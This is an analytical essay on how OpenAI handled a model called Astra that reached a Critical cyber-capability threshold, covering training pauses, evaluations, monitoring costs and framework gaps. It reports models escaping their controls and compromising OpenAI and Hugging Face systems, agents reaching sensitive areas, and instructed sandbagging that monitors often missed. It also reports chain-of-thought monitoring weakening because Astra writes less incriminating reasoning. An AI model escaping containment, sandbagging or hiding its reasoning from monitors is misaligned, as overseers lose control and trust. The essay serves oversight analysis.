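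This warning came with no visible safety margin. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below its critical levels, but OpenAI's first public finding about Astra was that the model might already be past the threshold. An automated test may have given an earlier signal inside the company, though OpenAI has not mentioned one. At 35-fold growth a year, effective compute rises 1.3-fold in 28 days. That is a small increase, but any increase is too much when there is no margin. OpenAI therefore had to rely on interim safeguards and slower training for protection during the interval.

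OpenAI applied some of these immediately. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. A White House official confirmed that the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

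OpenAI thus treated a possibly dangerous model as a dangerous one, although version 2 of its framework did not require this. It tightened its rules when the assessment had barely begun, whereas the presumption in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework took effect at the end of the full assessment.

### What stopped and what continued

An earlier security incident, which did not involve Astra, caused part of the slowdown. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls around them during an internal cybersecurity evaluation earlier in the summer. They compromised some of OpenAI's systems and some of Hugging Face's. In the week of the Astra warning, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing its research to improve security.

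OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra. It has not published the dates of the pause. On 18 August OpenAI attributed the general slowdown to both the incident and the Astra warning, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* did the same. On 1 September OpenAI said only that the two-week pause followed the incident. The pause may have begun before 6 August, so it is doubtful evidence that a capability warning alone would make the company stop training.

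The hold on the largest planned run is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI delayed that run while it used smaller ones to check how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI later said the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra. The hold therefore limited the growth of Astra's successors more than that of Astra, which could still change through the smaller runs.

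OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced the confirmed result. The restart depended on new safety and security requirements being in place, not on the outcome of the capability assessment. OpenAI was already applying its strictest security rules to Astra, so a positive result would have added little to them. Waiting would have mattered only if the assessment had found something worse than the company was already assuming.

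OpenAI continued to use Astra internally under conditions. According to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an Astra model had to pass a new alignment test before staff could use it as a coding agent, and a period of restricted use followed. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research.

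### The evidence added in August

A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction.

OpenAI's tests included ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one.

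The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Some were disclosed in August, so OpenAI must have completed the test around the time of the warning or later. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far less computation, and found two previously unreported flaws.

The most direct evidence came from tests on widely used software. Experts supervised the tests for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to give the model any ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. An attack on an operating system took less than 12 hours. Run one after the other, these tests would take little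 more than two days, so most of the 25 days between the two announcements must have been spent on other things, presumably preparation, checking and work on safeguards.

An outside assessment found more mixed results. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber ability, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Most of the medium and hard challenges also remained unsolved, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

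Different test conditions may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and let it direct up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet and chose other targets. But the threshold refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI has described success against one browser and one operating system. To reach its conclusion, OpenAI had to judge that Astra would succeed against other systems too. The published tests do not prove this, but the judgement is reasonable, particularly as the company had already built most of the safeguards that a positive finding would require.

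A negative finding would have been harder to defend. When testers instructed Astra to sandbag, or do badly on purpose, and to hide it, the monitors often missed it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this without being told to. The cybersecurity result is unaffected, because a model cannot produce a working browser attack by sandbagging. The monitors' failures do weaken the system card's conclusions that Astra is below Critical for biology and below High for AI self-improvement, although OpenAI did not report that Astra had sandbagged those tests.

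### Which version OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI has not said whether the checkpoint that prompted the warning was the one it later confirmed, or whether it released either one. On 7 August it called Astra "one of our upcoming models", but by 18 August it was using the plural "Astra models". The system card mentions interim checkpoints, pre-release checkpoints that went to outside biology testers, and versions without the usual refusals, but it does not identify the checkpoint behind the cybersecurity results.

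The versions probably differ, since some of Astra's training continued in August and the company was strengthening its safety training. This hardly affects the capability finding, because further training is unlikely to have removed the ability.

The case shows how much time passed between the first warning and confirmation, but not how much the model's capabilities grew in that time. OpenAI published no scores on 7 August, and afterwards it used new tests, more computation and expert supervision. The additional evidence could therefore come from a stronger model, better elicitation of the same model, or both.

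OpenAI's published cybersecurity scores measure what Astra can do with the access that OpenAI gives approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary customers get more refusals, so the tested system also differs from the product they use.

Whether the versions match matters more for results about behaviour. OpenAI qualified or updated some of these results after the release. On 9 September it added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it added results for GPT-6 Astra on updated versions of some alignment tests.

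### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI has quantified only the computing power that monitoring requires. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) that it monitors, though the figure varies a great deal between tasks. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine", which overstates it because the 20% applies only to monitored work. If that work took up half of a company's computing power, monitoring it would need another tenth of the total.

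The monitoring is mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. Since 7 August, it has also covered all other use of Astra with tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. False alarms can therefore take up research time as well as computation.

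OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* concluded that containing autonomous models may now require substantial computing resources and slow training. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended similar monitoring to customers' use of tools, at a "significant compute cost".

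OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task that runs through another company's software stops.

People who defend computer systems may lose the most. At launch only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, so most organisations could not use it to find their own weaknesses before an attacker did. OpenAI acknowledged this, but one of its researchers, Fouad Matin, replied that the same abilities would make attackers more effective if the company released them without safeguards. Both points are sound, and their relative weight depends on how soon other developers offer similar abilities. If they do so within months, a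 long delay for defenders uses up much of their head start.

### When the assessment is itself a hazard

OpenAI says it paused both evaluation and training of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The August posts suggest the pause in evaluation was partial. OpenAI was still benchmarking Astra on 7 August, and on 18 August some of its evaluations met the new security rules while others were on hold.

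A company might stop testing a model it is worried about because some tests are dangerous. A multiple-choice virology test is harmless by itself, but a realistic test of cyberattack ability gives the model tools, a target and encouragement to attack, usually with its refusals weakened so that testers can see its full ability. If the model is as capable as the testers fear, they are running it when it is least restrained.

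This reverses the usual order, in which the result of the assessment decides which safeguards the model needs. Before it can safely test for a dangerous capability, the developer has to secure its own systems as though the model had it. Suppose an assessment takes four weeks and the safeguards take three, including two for internal security. A developer that tests first and then builds the safeguards finishes in seven weeks. If it does the internal security work first, it still finishes in seven weeks but gets the result two weeks later. The security work is wasted only if the model turns out to be harmless.

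Continuing to train during those two weeks is risky because, at 81-fold growth a year, effective compute rises by a factor of about 1.2 while nobody is measuring what the model can do. Training should therefore pause whenever testing does. OpenAI partly did this by holding back its largest run while continuing smaller ones.

Making the test safer can also make it less informative. A model tested without web access or with its refusals intact may score well below what an attacker could get it to do, so the developer needs a larger safety margin to cover the larger possible underestimate. If the model is already close to a threshold, a heavily restricted test may tell the developer so little that it would be better to assume the model has crossed the threshold and spend the time on safeguards.

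The first stage has the same problem, since it happens before anyone knows the model needs special care. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model involved in the Hugging Face incident because it had underestimated what the model could do. The new monitoring rules partly address this. They apply to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates below Critical, so the company should be monitoring its next models before a test gives the first warning.

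The findings of a successful test are also sensitive. Astra found real flaws in widely used software, and both OpenAI and Irregular reported flaws it found so that the software's maintainers could fix them. OpenAI had good reason to withhold the product names and attack details, as it did, but outsiders therefore cannot examine the strongest evidence for the Critical rating.

### Doubts about the monitoring

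OpenAI relied heavily on monitoring during the interval, including monitoring of the model's written chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that chain-of-thought monitoring works less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes while reasoning and is less likely to write down anything incriminating.

The UK's AI Security Institute came to a similar view after testing Astra. It found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra does so. It also had limited time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent, the role in which the model would do the most harm. On long simulated attacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. If customers have the same problem, an outsider who relies on those summaries will miss much of the model's reasoning.

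OpenAI replies that the worrying results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Monitors given the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught much more than those given only its reasoning, although OpenAI's own production system sometimes failed to give serious cases the highest priority. The monitoring is therefore useful as a backup to other safeguards, but it would be weak as the main safeguard because it works best when the model is not trying to hide anything.

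### The halt rule and the promised new framework

Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had to halt development at Critical capability until it had specified safeguards. The company went further by slowing down before it had confirmed Critical capability, and by holding its large run until new requirements were in place rather than just specified. It also did less than the framework required, because it never announced a complete halt and some training of Astra continued.

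Whether this broke the rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied from the confirmation on 1 September, no halt was required because OpenAI had its safeguards ready. If it applied from the night of 6 August, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified the safeguards. It listed its first controls on 7 August, and by 18 August it had defined stronger security requirements for its research and begun to introduce them. The framework had no instructions for the period when a crossing was possible but unconfirmed, which in this case lasted from 6 August to 1 September.

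OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but did not do so. On 18 August it announced that a revised framework would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. The current framework focuses on what a model can do and mostly requires safeguards before release. OpenAI now wants evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

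The timing leaves OpenAI open to the criticism that it rewrote its rules only after a failure. Axios reported the company's response that the breach was only one reason and that it was raising its standards in general because its models were becoming more capable. By its own account, OpenAI introduced its first restrictions immediately after the incident and had not previously monitored every training run and test in which models used tools, which partly supports the criticism. However, the rules specific to Astra date from the capability warning.

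The revision has so far come in pieces. OpenAI was still preparing a framework to codify its training guidelines when it published them on 28 September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Under the guidelines, each senior reviewer should be able to veto a training run, and a member of another team should write a dissenting report that the training team has to answer, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Training should also stop automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

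A day later, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, after more reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. That was about a month after the large run restarted.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and release, but no successor to version 2 appears to have followed by early December. Critical is the highest level in version 2, so a model much more capable than Astra at cyberattacks would cross no further threshold. No capability result would therefore require OpenAI to ask whether Astra's safeguards are still strong enough.
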